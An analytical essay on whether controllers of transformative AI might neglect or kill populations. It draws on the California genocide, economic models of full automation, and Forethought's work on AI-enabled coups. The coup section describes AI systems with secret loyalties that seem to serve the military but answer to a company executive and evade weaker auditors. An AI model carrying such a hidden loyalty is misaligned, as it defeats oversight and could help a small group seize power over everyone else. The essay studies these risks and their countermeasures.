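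Before the gold rush, California's ranches relied heavily on Native workers. The gold rush brought newcomers who could do this work themselves, so the settlers as a group needed Native labour much less, though they still used it. A state law of 1850 legalised the indenture of Native people, which in practice was close to slavery, and raiders attacked villages to capture children for sale. Cook estimated that they took 3,000 to 4,000 children between 1852 and 1867. The demand for labour became another reason for violence, because raiders who wanted the children had no use for their parents.

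Much of the killing began with hunger, after miners and ranchers took the land and destroyed the salmon runs and the oaks whose acorns were a staple food. Starving people killed settlers' cattle, and the settlers retaliated against whole villages. An army captain reported in 1859 that whites had killed about 600 Yuki people within a year in the Round Valley area of northern California. Later that year the governor authorised a company of volunteers under Walter Jarboe, who had told him that "nothing short of extermination" would rid the country of the tribe. The governor warned Jarboe not to wage such a war, but when he disbanded the company a few months later, he thanked the men for how they had conducted the campaign. Jarboe claimed to have killed 283 warriors, and other reports show that his men also killed women and children.

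Ranchers, miners, vigilantes, state militiamen and federal soldiers all took part in the killing. Ostler estimates that the army killed 1,300 to 2,300 people between 1851 and 1873. The state spent $1.5 million on militia expeditions in the 1850s, and Congress also helped fund them. An armed settler could therefore draw public pay for clearing Native people from land he or his neighbours wanted. The legal risk was small because California law barred courts from convicting a white man on the word of a Native witness.

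The historian Benjamin Madley made the most thorough count of the dead. His book *An American Genocide* (2016) lists killings in nearly 200 pages of appendices, according to The Nation's *Naming America’s Own Genocide*. He found that non-Natives killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Native Californians from 1846 to 1873, and probably more. In the same years the Native population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000, so the killings account for roughly 8 to 13% of the decline. USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* attributes the rest to disease, exposure, starvation, displacement, abductions and forced labour.

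The historian Gary Clayton Anderson disputes the scale of the killing and the word "genocide". He thinks that settlers murdered about 2,000 people, and that disease had already reduced the Native population to 35,000 by 1851, before most of the massacres. Ostler found that the reports Anderson used covered only parts of each region. For the southern Central Valley and the surrounding hills, for example, Anderson estimated 5,200 to 5,500 people, while an official who had spent months there estimated 25,000 to 30,000 for a similar area. The federal superintendent for the state put the total at 75,000 to 100,000 in late 1852. Anderson gave no source for his figure of 2,000 murders. Ostler's case is much stronger, although Madley's count also depends on settlers' reports, and some killers exaggerated. The superintendent's estimate also rules out a claim Blakemore repeats on History.com, that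 100,000 Native people died in the first two years of the gold rush.

Scholars who accept large death tolls still disagree about whether the deaths amounted to genocide. Madley applies the United Nations definition, which requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part. Michael Magliari, another historian, would reserve the word for campaigns of extermination, which he thinks some Native communities suffered but most did not. Alan Taylor, who reviewed Madley's book, objects to applying a term coined for the Nazis' industrial killing to the much weaker governments of the 1850s. The settlers' mixed motives matter more than the label for judging what those who control transformative AI might do. Jarboe wanted the Yuki dead, but many other settlers wanted land and safe cattle and didn't care whether the people in the way moved, starved or were killed. The state's first governor, Peter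 Burnett, predicted a war of extermination that would continue until "the Indian race becomes extinct", as if nobody could prevent it.

In 1851 and 1852, federal commissioners negotiated 18 treaties that would have reserved less than a tenth of California for Native communities. The Senate refused to ratify them. Officials later set up small reservations, but corruption and neglect made them deadly. In 1859, eight or ten people a day were dying of syphilis and lack of food on one farm in Round Valley. No outside power intervened, and no court stopped the killing. It subsided when few people were left to resist. Taylor's review, *‘An American Genocide,’ by Benjamin Madley* (2016), dates the end of the worst period to 1873, when Americans put down the last group resistance in the state.

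Madley's highest figure for California is less than a third of the 50,000 deaths that Esteban and colleagues use to define mass killing, so the worst destruction of a population in these three cases would not count as a mass killing. In 1860, a series of attacks killed between 153 and 300 of the roughly 800 Wiyot people of Humboldt Bay, or about a fifth to more than a third of them.

### Wealth with and without killing

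People can use mass violence to pursue wealth. Leopold's companies made their money through violence, and Californian settlers used it to clear land they wanted. In England alone, the powerful got what they wanted almost entirely through the law. The wealth-concentration hypothesis is therefore too strong if it implies that someone who wants only money has no reason to kill. Such a person has a reason whenever violence is the cheapest way to get something valuable and nobody will punish it.

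Political protection fits the outcomes better than the need for labour does. The rubber companies killed many workers and English landowners did not, though both needed labour. The English poor had no vote, but they had courts, poor relief and a Parliament that would not have tolerated a massacre of Englishmen over grazing rights. The Congolese and the Native Californians had almost no such protection, and those who took their land or labour regarded them as inferior. Three cases can't show how much law, racism and distance each contributed, especially as they usually went together.

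Obedient AI would remove the motive behind the Congo's violence, which was to force villagers to collect rubber. A controller with machines to do that work is unlikely to repeat Leopold's methods for his reasons. California is the closer precedent for a controller who wants land, because the settlers wanted Native people's land rather than their labour.

Defenders of the wealth-concentration hypothesis can answer that a controller of transformative AI would be far richer than a prospector with a few cattle, and could easily build somewhere else or pay people to move. That is a good reason to expect less violence than in California, where many of the killers were poor men competing for the same valleys. But the United States was also rich enough to leave Native Californians a tenth of the state, and it chose not to. Great wealth didn't satisfy Leopold either. He was already a king when he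 went into the rubber business, and he spent much of the profit on palaces and monuments.

These cases support the mass-harm hypothesis mainly because they led to many deaths that nobody planned. In both the Congo and California, hunger and disease probably killed many more people than weapons did, and those responsible could see it happening. They carried on because stopping would have cost them money and they lost little from the deaths. A controller who wanted something that other people lived on, and who answered to nobody, could cause similar harm without being any crueller than they were.

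## An economy in which capital does all the work

The wealth-concentration hypothesis concerns people who would be richer than anyone in history, unlike the settlers of gold-rush California. In its full economic form, the hypothesis is that if machines could do every job, their owners would receive almost all income and could support everyone else for a sum they would hardly notice. The claim about income is probably right, with some exceptions. The claim about support is right once the economy is rich enough, but it may be wrong in the years before then, when support is still expensive and many people have already lost their jobs.

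### Wages when machines can do every job

Economists use a production function to describe how an economy turns inputs into output. Let *K* be capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, and *L* the number of workers. A common textbook formula for output, *Y*, is

*Y* = ∛(*K* × *L*²).

Production here requires both machines and people. If the number of machines rises eightfold and the number of workers stays the same, output doubles. Wages double too, because employers have idle machines and compete for people to run them. Workers always receive two-thirds of income and the owners of capital one-third, which is close to the long-standing split in rich countries.

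This pattern is one reason many economists rejected Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a much-discussed 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, each extra hammer was worth less because no worker was free to use it, so the rich drove down their own returns by accumulating capital, and wages rose. Robots would remove this limit by supplying the extra labor.

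If one machine can replace one worker at every task, then output is *Y* = *K* + *L*, where *K* is the number of machines and *L* is the number of workers. Employers will pay no more for a worker than they would for a machine that could do the same work. This wage stays the same however many machines there are, while the owners' income grows with every new machine.

The table compares this case with two variants. In the middle column, machines can do everything alone but people still add to output, and *Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)². In the last column, machines and people are interchangeable but both need land, *T*, which is in fixed supply, and *Y* = (*K* + *L*)⁰·⁹⁵ × *T*⁰·⁰⁵. Land then earns 5% of income, roughly the share that Trammell and Patel give for all natural resources today. Wages are relative to the first row.

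| Machines per worker | Interchangeable | People still add something | Interchangeable, with limited land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wage 1, workers' share 50% | Wage 1, workers' share 50% | Wage 1, workers' share 48% |
| 81 | Wage 1, workers' share 1.2% | Wage 5, workers' share 10% | Wage 0.83, workers' share 1.2% |
| 9,801 | Wage 1, workers' share 0.01% | Wage 50, workers' share 1% | Wage 0.65, workers' share 0.01% |

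In all three cases the workers' share of income falls towards zero, but wages may stay flat, rise fiftyfold or fall by a third. They could fall much further if land became a tighter limit than this formula assumes. They could also fall if investors moved their money from tools for human workers to factories that need none, leaving people with hardly any equipment. Whether full automation made workers richer or destitute, their work would make up so little of the economy that the economy's owners could do without it.

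In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) doubts that the workers' share of income would fall to zero. People keep saving and buying machines only while the return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting, which he puts at perhaps 3 to 5% a year. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 60 or 70%. Scarce land could push the return down, and so could rapid progress, because each new generation of AI makes the last one obsolete and investors have to earn back the loss. If capital's share stopped at 70% in an economy ten times as large as today's, workers would still earn about five times as much as they do now. Albrecht's scenario is quite plausible for the transition, but it assumes that owners still need people and leaves open what owners would do once that changed.

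People might also keep earning if the owners want things that only humans can provide. In an interview with Patel in June 2026, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print and valued it much more highly if a person had made it. When the experimenters said there would be 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped sharply, while the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Imas thinks people pay for a connection with the artist, and that doctors could keep their jobs for a similar reason even if machines did everything except talk to the patient. Starbucks's experience offers some support. According to MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?*, the company automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and went back to handwritten notes and ceramic cups.

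If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on human company, and workers' share of income might even rise. Trammell, who took part in the same interview, expects the opposite. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people would have all the yurts, yoghurt and horses they could use and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new goods to buy, and singers still earn a negligible share of income.

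Even a small share of a huge economy could be a lot of money. But wealthy owners would choose whom to hire, and they could use only so much human company. If 1,000 owners each employed 10,000 singers, doctors and attendants, they would employ about 0.1% of humanity.

### Who would own the machines

If work pays little, people's incomes depend on what they own, and ownership is far more unequal than pay. The World Inequality Report 2026 estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about 75% of the world's wealth and the poorest half own about 2%. According to Trammell and Patel, the US Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. It is above 0.9 for company shares, which would probably gain most from automation. They also report that the richest 1% of households own 54% of the shares that Americans hold in listed companies, and the poorest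 half own 1%. Poorer Americans' wealth is mostly housing, and old houses are of no use in automated production.

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argued in 2024 that AI would make such differences permanent. He made the argument under the name L Rudolf L in "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition" (AGI is AI that can do any mental work a person can). According to Astral Codex Ten's reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Laine reasons that people without money can now rise by working or founding a company, but AI would do both better. Everyone would also have equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and keep their ranking. In the best case, Laine expects a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

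Trammell and Patel think wealth gaps would widen, because some owners save more than others and the best investments are often closed to small savers. Private companies, whose shares the public can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. In the long run, almost everything would belong to the people who were richest at the start, saved most and took the right amount of risk. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to use foreign equipment to make their cheap labour much more productive. Natural resources would not make up for this, because even if the poorest countries owned all of them, they would probably receive only about 5% of world income for a long time.

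Governments could redistribute the wealth. Astral Codex Ten considers this fairly likely, because voters who accept billionaires for the sake of growth might feel differently about billionaires who are immortal and don't work. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in one respect, since nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard. The main obstacle they see is that capital moves easily between countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its taxes, so all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes almost a decade for the second country to have twice as much of it as the first. If capital earns 100%, it takes less than a year. They therefore think that only a worldwide tax would work, and that a country which attracted most of the capital might become too powerful for the others to punish.

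All this assumes that legal ownership still counts. *Dos Capital*, Zvi's reply to Trammell and Patel, lists among their unstated assumptions that everyone will keep respecting private property, however much of it one person has. This matters because an owner and a controller may be different people. Courts enforce a pensioner's claim to shares in an AI company, but a controller whom armed machines obey could cancel it. As long as there are several powerful owners, each has some reason to leave the pensioner's shares alone, since seizing them would set a precedent that a stronger rival could use, but a single controller has no such reason.

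Zvi also expects that if democracy ended and a limited group of people kept control, most such groups would redistribute something, would not try to stop inequality from becoming extreme, and would want to stay in charge. This is close to the wealth-concentration hypothesis, but he gives no evidence for it.

### Would the rich still fear war?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel traced large reductions in inequality since the Stone Age to four causes: wars that mobilised whole populations, violent revolutions, state collapse and epidemics. In Japan, the richest 1% received about 20% of all income in 1938 and just over 6% in 1945. Bombing caused part of the fall, and the government's wartime taxes and controls on rents and dividends caused much of the rest. This record gives anyone who owns a great deal good reason to want peace.

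Automation would weaken this reason in several ways. Governments that conscripted millions of men taxed the rich heavily, partly to pay for the army and partly to make the burden look fair. A government with an army of machines would not need to make the burden look fair. Epidemics hurt landowners by making workers scarce. After the Black Death, wages rose in much of western Europe and landlords struggled to find tenants. If machines did all the work, half the population could die without owners having to pay anyone a higher wage. Revolutions would rarely succeed against machine soldiers that don't change sides.

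Physical destruction would remain a danger to the owners of capital, and perhaps a greater one than before, because capital would produce everything and data centres are easy to find. Owners would therefore still have a strong reason to avoid war with one another. They would not have this reason to avoid killing unarmed people if they could do so without damaging factories.

Trammell and Patel argue that people can have power because they are necessary for production or because they can destroy things, and they hope that ordinary people could keep some of the second kind. AI might give it to many people, for example by helping them make a virus, and a society with enough imagination might turn a milder version of it into a lasting say in how laws are made. In a comment below their essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that a virus endangers people much more than it endangers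 a state run by machines, and that if the threat did work, a large free population would be a serious liability, which a self-interested state would want to reduce. This reply is more convincing, because people nobody needs are in most danger while they can still do harm.

### What it would cost to support everyone

The argument that owners would have no reason to let people die depends on how much it would cost to support them. An income of $20,000 a year for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost $164 trillion. World output is now about $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, or less than $15,000 per person.

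| World output | Cost of $20,000 a year for everyone |
|---|---|
| Today's | 137% of output |
| 10 times today's | 14% |
| 100 times today's | 1.4% |
| 1,000 times today's | 0.14% |

The payment is impossible today. In an economy ten times as large, it would take a share of output comparable to a large welfare programme. It becomes cheap enough for a rich owner to ignore only at a hundred times today's output. If the economy grew by 3% a year, roughly today's rate, a tenfold increase would take 78 years. At 30% a year, it would take less than nine years, and a hundredfold increase less than eighteen. People could lose their jobs at the start of that period.

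Bare survival costs much less. At $3 a day, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, supporting everyone would cost about $9 trillion a year, or 7.5% of today's output. So even early in the transition, owners who let people starve could hardly claim they had no choice.

Optimists about AI usually focus on how much richer the economy would be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible future with enough abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy, although it also warns that whoever controls superintelligent AI might take over. Zvi thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everybody alive in great comfort. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* goes further, arguing that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. But robots would grow food for people who don't own them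 only if their owners told them to. Zvi makes a similar point against people who trust markets to solve the problem, arguing that anyone without capital would starve even as prices fell and quality rose.

### Greed, competition and land

An owner who wants to live well would gain almost nothing by cutting off the payments. A second yacht adds less comfort than the first, and Zvi asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing, even if other people owned galaxies.

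Some wants don't fade in this way. Stratechery argues that people's happiness depends on how they compare with others, so no amount of wealth is enough for someone whose rival has just as much. An owner might also want to live as long as possible, have thousands of descendants, or build something enormous. Such a person would value each 1.4% of a vast fortune as much as any other.

Even so, the loss would be small in practice. Suppose an owner and a rival start with the same capital and reinvest everything at 30% a year, but the owner first pays for everyone's $20,000 out of an economy a hundred times as large as today's. After many years, the owner's capital is still only about 1.4% smaller than the rival's, which puts the owner less than three weeks behind. If the payments begin when output is only ten times today's, the owner ends up about seven months behind. That could matter in an arms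 race, but an owner with no dangerous rival could easily accept it.

These results assume that the payment stays at $20,000. If the payer instead owed a constant 1.4% of output, its growth would slow from 30% to about 29.6% a year. It would be 15% smaller than the rival after 50 years and about half the rival's size after 200. Trammell and Patel argue that the thriftiest owners eventually own almost everything. That is therefore a problem for people who want a share of growth, but not for people who would settle for a fixed income. In Esteban and colleagues' model, too, rulers have more reason to kill as rents grow if people have a claim to a fixed share.

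Land could be a more serious problem than money, because $20,000 buys a comfortable life only at something like today's prices. Farming takes up nearly 5 billion hectares, or about 0.6 hectares per person. A solar farm of that size would generate about 50 kilowatts on average. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would be worth about $22,000 a year before the cost of the panels. Using the land to feed someone might therefore cost its owner roughly another $20,000 a year in lost income, on top of the allowance. This estimate is rough, since much farmland is poor pasture in cloudy places, but it shows that people could lose their food supply because someone else would pay more for the land, even if no one wanted to harm them.

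Land is plentiful at present. Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect land to stay cheap for a long time, and think that factories could also move to the open sea or into space. But the growth that makes support cheap also uses up land. Solar panels covering all of Earth's land would produce somewhat under 300 times as much energy as the world uses now, so an economy a thousand times larger would have to use energy much more efficiently or get it from somewhere else. Most owners would presumably build on deserts before wheat fields. However, nearby farmland with roads and water is often easier to build on than a desert, and people without legal or political protection have lost such land before, as the Native Californians did.

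### Whether a few generous owners would be enough

Perhaps a humanitarian catastrophe could be avoided even if most owners were selfish. In the discussion below *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, one participant argued that some of the people who end up with great wealth will be at least slightly altruistic. These people would surely rather give up a small share of their wealth, which might be as little as a millionth, than watch the largest humanitarian catastrophe in history.

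A millionth of output would not be enough to support everyone in an economy a thousand times as large as today's. Paying each person $20,000 a year would take about 1,400 millionths, and even $3 a day would take 75 millionths. But the argument doesn't depend on the share being as small as a millionth. People who owned only 1% of such an economy could pay everyone on Earth the $20,000 with 14% of their income. Some rich people already give away more than that, and some AI companies have promised to share their gains.

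Another participant answered that some of the very powerful would be kind and others not, and that history shows how indifferent most people are to abuses against a group they don't belong to. The first participant then imagined the altruists setting up sanctuaries and asked what the selfish owners would gain by interfering. The second asked why all the poor people would end up in the sanctuaries, when many of them would live under somebody less altruistic.

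Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten controllers each rule a tenth of the world's people, and that each has an independent 50% chance of being generous. The chance that at least one is generous is 99.9%, but on average half of the world's people would live under a controller who isn't. If there were only one controller, everyone's safety would depend on that controller's 50% chance of being generous.

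Generous controllers could try to pay to feed people in other controllers' territories or to move them out, and a controller who was merely greedy would have every reason to accept. Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which plutocrats rule their own planets and have to offer good conditions to attract subjects, which would work as long as people could leave. But a controller who enjoyed ruling over people would not let them go, and one who hated them or feared that they would come back armed might not want them to live elsewhere. A clever controller might also treat them as hostages and keep demanding more money. Altruists with money can therefore do a lot against neglect but much less against subjection or ideological killing.

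A third participant thought that altruists could protect people only by quickly seizing power themselves, before the others killed or enslaved nearly everyone. This participant worried less than most about power corrupting people, arguing that it mainly distorts what rulers know because subordinates flatter them, and that an obedient AI would tell them the truth. That may be partly right, but many rulers have done harm knowingly. The plan would also end the division of ownership among several people, which made a generous minority useful because at least one owner was likely to care.

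### An allowance that shrinks

Payments could also start out generous and decline over many years. In the same discussion, a participant who expected material interests to win out over ideals described how this might happen. People receive a basic income, but it buys a little less each year as the owners find uses for the resources that they consider worthier. Many people lose interest in the future and have fewer children. Some escape into artificial pleasures, which kind-hearted owners may promote because they believe this relieves suffering. As fewer people buy ordinary goods, those goods become scarcer and more expensive for those who still want an ordinary life. Some people riot. The owners are outraged by what they see as ingratitude and put the riots down with a lot of bloodshed, though at every step they are only using their own property or defending themselves.

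Such an economy would combine neglect with occasional massacres, but the population could shrink enormously without either. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before. After five generations, or roughly 150 years, the population would fall from 8.2 billion to about 250 million. Kaczynski expected his "humane" elite to cause this decline on purpose, but it could happen without anyone planning it.

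The weak point of the scenario is the owners' motive. If the allowance is fixed, it takes a smaller share of a growing economy every year, so the owners gain less and less from cutting it. The participant who described the decline thinks that people invent a justification for whatever is convenient, and cited Europeans who had mostly opposed enslaving fellow Christians but found religious reasons for slavery once they wanted cheap labour in the Americas. But slavery made planters rich, whereas cutting an allowance that cost 0.14% of output would make nobody noticeably richer.

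But governments do cut payments of about that size. In 2024 rich countries gave roughly 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid, and the people who depended on it had no vote in those countries. In 2025 several of the donors, including the United States and Britain, made or announced deep cuts, although the savings were small next to their total budgets.

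## A small group that seizes power with AI

A group that had taken over a state with AI might not have to answer to anyone, whereas a government that cuts foreign aid still has to face its own voters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, is mostly about how such a takeover could succeed and how to prevent one. It has only a few lines on what the winners would do next, including a warning that so much power in so few hands "could lead to atrocities".

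A group might use violence to take power, to defeat rivals who could still stop it, or against people who can no longer threaten it. The claim that controllers would have no reason to kill is mainly about the last case, which a group could reach only after taking power and defeating its rivals.

### How a few people could take over a state

Forethought has in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, and that can also run robots able to replace soldiers. The people best placed to misuse it would be heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior officers. Three things would make a coup more likely:

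- *Open loyalty to one leader.* A president could insist that military AI obey his orders, and as commander-in-chief he would have a respectable argument for it. The makers might then train the system to follow both the president and the law without settling which comes first.
- *Secret loyalty.* An AI system could appear to serve the army or the government while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. If AI systems also developed their own successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Auditors with weaker AI might not find it.
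- *Exclusive access.* A few people could have far better AI than everyone else. Rising costs may leave only one or two developers, companies may keep the most dangerous abilities from the public, and AI may replace the employees who would otherwise have used the best models too.

These conditions reinforce each other. For example, an executive with exclusive access could more easily build in a secret loyalty because nobody else would have the means to detect it.

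A few battalions can be enough to carry out a coup if the other forces stay out. According to Forethought, this happened in some of the more than 200 coups that succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies hardly ever have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That loyalty would offer much less protection if one person commanded enough machines that could fight in place of soldiers.

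Armies usually adopt new technology slowly, and Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours raised this as an objection. Hadshar replied that slowness makes her more worried, because an army with little practice in checking new systems might suddenly buy many of them during a crisis and check them badly. Her example of military haste is the Manhattan Project, which took only four or five years. But a bomb handled by a few specialists differs from an army of robots, so the example shows only that governments can hurry when they are frightened.

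Hadshar also disagrees with Davidson about how much coups matter. She puts more weight on wealth and control of information, which could let a small group make the important decisions while elections continued. The group might gain power this way without hurting anybody.

Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low. It recommends AI that refuses to break the law, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no single person may direct enough armed machines to stage a coup. Many potential plotters would probably act only if they had an easy chance, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts.

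### Why rulers have needed supporters

Even dictators have so far depended on other people to fight, administer and produce for them. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues built their *selectorate theory* on this fact in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in who rules, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. The coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy and a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship. A ruler stays in power by treating the coalition better than a challenger would.

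Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on staying in power. The ruler could give cash to the coalition whose support they need, or fund hospitals worth $300 a year to every inhabitant. If the coalition is 1,000 officers, each could get $1 million, and they would hardly notice the hospitals. If it is 10 million voters, each could get only $100, so the hospitals are a better way to keep their support. The hospitals become the better choice once the coalition exceeds about 3.3 million people. In this theory, rulers provide for the general population when they need the support of too many people to bribe.

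Bueno de Mesquita illustrates the theory with Leopold II, who needed broad support in Belgium but almost none in the Congo. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the statistical evidence for the theory disappears once the analysis properly accounts for how democratic a country is. The size of the coalition may therefore matter less than the elections, courts and free press that usually come with a large one.

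Obedient AI could let a ruler govern without a coalition. The ruler in the example would then spend nothing on officers or hospitals and keep the whole $1 billion.

Selectorate theory explains why such a ruler might neglect people, but not why he would kill them. He even has one less motive to kill, because rulers have often taken land and businesses from other people to reward their supporters, and a ruler without supporters doesn't need to do this.

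The people in most immediate danger might be the ruler's own allies. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders carried out about two-thirds of the unconstitutional removals of dictators between the Second World War and 2008. A new ruler therefore has good reason to fear the people who helped him, and Forethought points out that AI could let him replace even his closest allies. If they foresee this, they should refuse to help unless each of them controls some of the AI systems. Sharing control in this way would give them some protection from each other, but it would not protect anyone outside the group.

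### Violence during the takeover

Coups differ enormously in how many people they kill. In Portugal in 1974, officers ended a dictatorship that had lasted more than four decades. Hardly anyone was willing to fight for the old regime, and only a handful of people died. In Indonesia, the army blamed the Communist Party for a failed coup attempt in 1965 and set out to destroy it. The party had around three million members, and the generals regarded it as a rival for power. Soldiers and militias killed at least 500,000 people, by most estimates, as General Suharto took over the government.

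None of the takeovers that Forethought imagines includes a massacre. In one, the head of a national AI project has combat robots surround the White House. In another, a president imposes martial law and disbands the legislature. The plotters act against officials because officials could stop them, and most citizens find out afterward. A leader who removed the checks on his power one at a time might not need force.

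A half-successful coup would be more dangerous to civilians. If part of the army stayed loyal to the old government, civil war could follow, and about a third of the civil wars that Esteban and colleagues studied involved mass killing. Crowds might also protest before the new rulers felt secure. Such confrontations have sometimes ended because soldiers refused to fire, but obedient machines would not refuse. If the rulers had excellent surveillance, they could arrest a few hundred organisers instead of shooting at a crowd. Whether they did so would depend on how frightened they were and how much time they thought they had.

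### Rivals who cannot trust each other's promises

A group that had taken over one country would still have to deal with the others, and perhaps with competitors at home. War with any of them would destroy much of what the two sides were fighting over, so both should prefer almost any deal that reflects their strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the *commitment problem* as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A side that is about to become much stronger cannot convincingly promise to respect today's deal later, so the other side may attack while it still has a chance.

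Suppose countries A and B compete for control of a future worth 100, including 5 in income this year. Today each would have a 50% chance of winning a war. The winner would get everything, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. Next year A will have much better AI and a 90% chance of winning.

| | Expected result for A | Expected result for B |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 40 | 40 |
| B waits until next year | At least 95 | At most 5 |
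| Equal division that both sides keep | 50 | 50 |

If B waits, it can get at most this year's income. By next year, B would have a 10% chance of winning a war for the remaining 95. That chance would be worth 9.5, less than the 10 the war would cost, so B would have to accept whatever A demanded. B therefore attacks now. Both countries would be better off with the equal division, and A would promise it, but B knows that A could break the promise a year later without risk. This can happen even if neither ruler is cruel, mistaken or unusually greedy.

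In this example, B would not attack if each side lost more than 45 by fighting, because B would then get less than 5 and would do better to wait. Nuclear weapons deter attacks in roughly this way. A slower change would also prevent the war. If A's chance of winning rose only to 52%, A could offer B enough to keep the peace.

AI could make the commitment problem unusually severe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if the United States began to pull clearly ahead, China might have an incentive to stop it by force while it still could. If growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even when both sides follow the same path. A shift in power that once took decades could then take a year. Cyber-attacks could also make war look less destructive, because an attacker might capture the other side's machines instead of destroying them.

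Some historians explain the First World War partly this way, because German generals feared that Russia would be too strong to defeat by 1917. The war killed about nine million soldiers and millions of civilians. Esteban and colleagues found no mass killing in wars between countries from 1960 to 2000, but none of those wars involved a nuclear power fighting for its survival. Rival controllers could kill enormous numbers of people without wanting to, because the data centres, power stations and command posts they might attack are often near cities.

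Rivals within a country can face the same problem. A president may fear that an AI company will soon be too powerful to regulate, while the company's head fears that the government will seize it first. 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone believes others are trying to consolidate power, some will try to seize it pre-emptively. Even publicising the danger could make this worse.

AI might also solve the commitment problem. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI systems may become able to enforce agreements permanently, although nobody knows whether this would work. In the example, A and B could build such a system together, inspect it, and give it the power to punish whoever broke the deal. This would remove the reason for war. But if A and B were dictatorships, they could use the same method to divide the world between them permanently, and their subjects could no longer hope that a foreign power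 would free them.

### Why the winners might commit atrocities

Once a group had no serious rivals, fear would be a much weaker reason for violence. 80,000 Hours argues that the group might still commit atrocities, mainly because its members may be malevolent or extremely selfish to begin with, or because power may corrupt them.

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann discussed the first of these dangers in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). By malevolence they mean high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people coldly for one's own ends). They argue that dictators with these traits, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, contributed to some of history's worst catastrophes, and that advanced technology could make such people even more dangerous.

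Even if malevolent people are rare, they may be common among those who try to seize power. If 1% of people were malevolent, and they were 20 times as likely as others to attempt a coup when they got the chance, they would make up about 17% of those who attempt one. If they were 100 times as likely, they would make up about half.

These figures are invented, and the historical evidence is hard to interpret. Writers usually diagnose dictators after the killing and partly because of it. A fair test would also count the malevolent rulers who killed few people, and nobody has a reliable list of them. AI might change who succeeds in seizing power. A traditional plotter has to spend years winning the loyalty of armed men, whereas someone with obedient machines might only need to hold the right job at the right time. Such an opportunist could be much like other company heads or politicians, who are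 ambitious but mostly not sadists.

"Power corrupts" can mean that power changes people's characters or that it changes their incentives. 80,000 Hours bases its argument mainly on incentives, since secure rulers could abandon their good intentions without facing consequences. If the chance that a ruler turned on the population were one in a thousand each year, the chance would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. AI systems that kept a regime going for that long might also preserve its founder's good intentions, but only if the founder gave up the power to change the systems' instructions.

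Pol Pot and the few colleagues who led the Khmer Rouge with him emptied Cambodia's cities within days of their victory in 1975, abolished money and forced almost everyone to work on the land. The regime executed many of its victims, and many others died of hunger, overwork and disease. Their rule supports the claim that a few people can cause mass death for the sake of an idea, even when doing so ruins their own country.

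The Khmer Rouge is a weaker precedent for a controller whose hold on power is secure. Its leaders relied on tens of thousands of armed followers and feared both traitors and Vietnam. Most of the prisoners in their main interrogation centre, Tuol Sleng, came from the movement's own ranks. Greater security might have made the leaders less murderous, although it would not have changed what they believed. They lost power because Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978. A similar regime in the country with the best AI might face no army able to remove it. Forethought warns that the leaders of a coup in that country could end up controlling the rest of the world too.

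### Why a secure ruler might leave people alone

The most important argument against these fears is that secure rulers would no longer need repression to stay in power. They could also avoid its drawbacks, such as hatred, bad publicity and the danger of arming a secret police. But 80,000 Hours concedes that spite or fanaticism might still drive them to repression.

The argument depends on whether the ruler feels secure, and rulers can feel threatened even when nobody can overthrow them. By 1937 Stalin had defeated all his rivals in the Communist Party. That year and the next, his police shot about 680,000 people. Some historians think he feared that traitors would help the enemy in the coming war, so he may have felt less secure than he looks in hindsight. AI that watched everyone and reported accurately could have shown him that most of his victims were no danger to him. But it could also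 have reported every joke and complaint about him, and it would have made punishing people easier.

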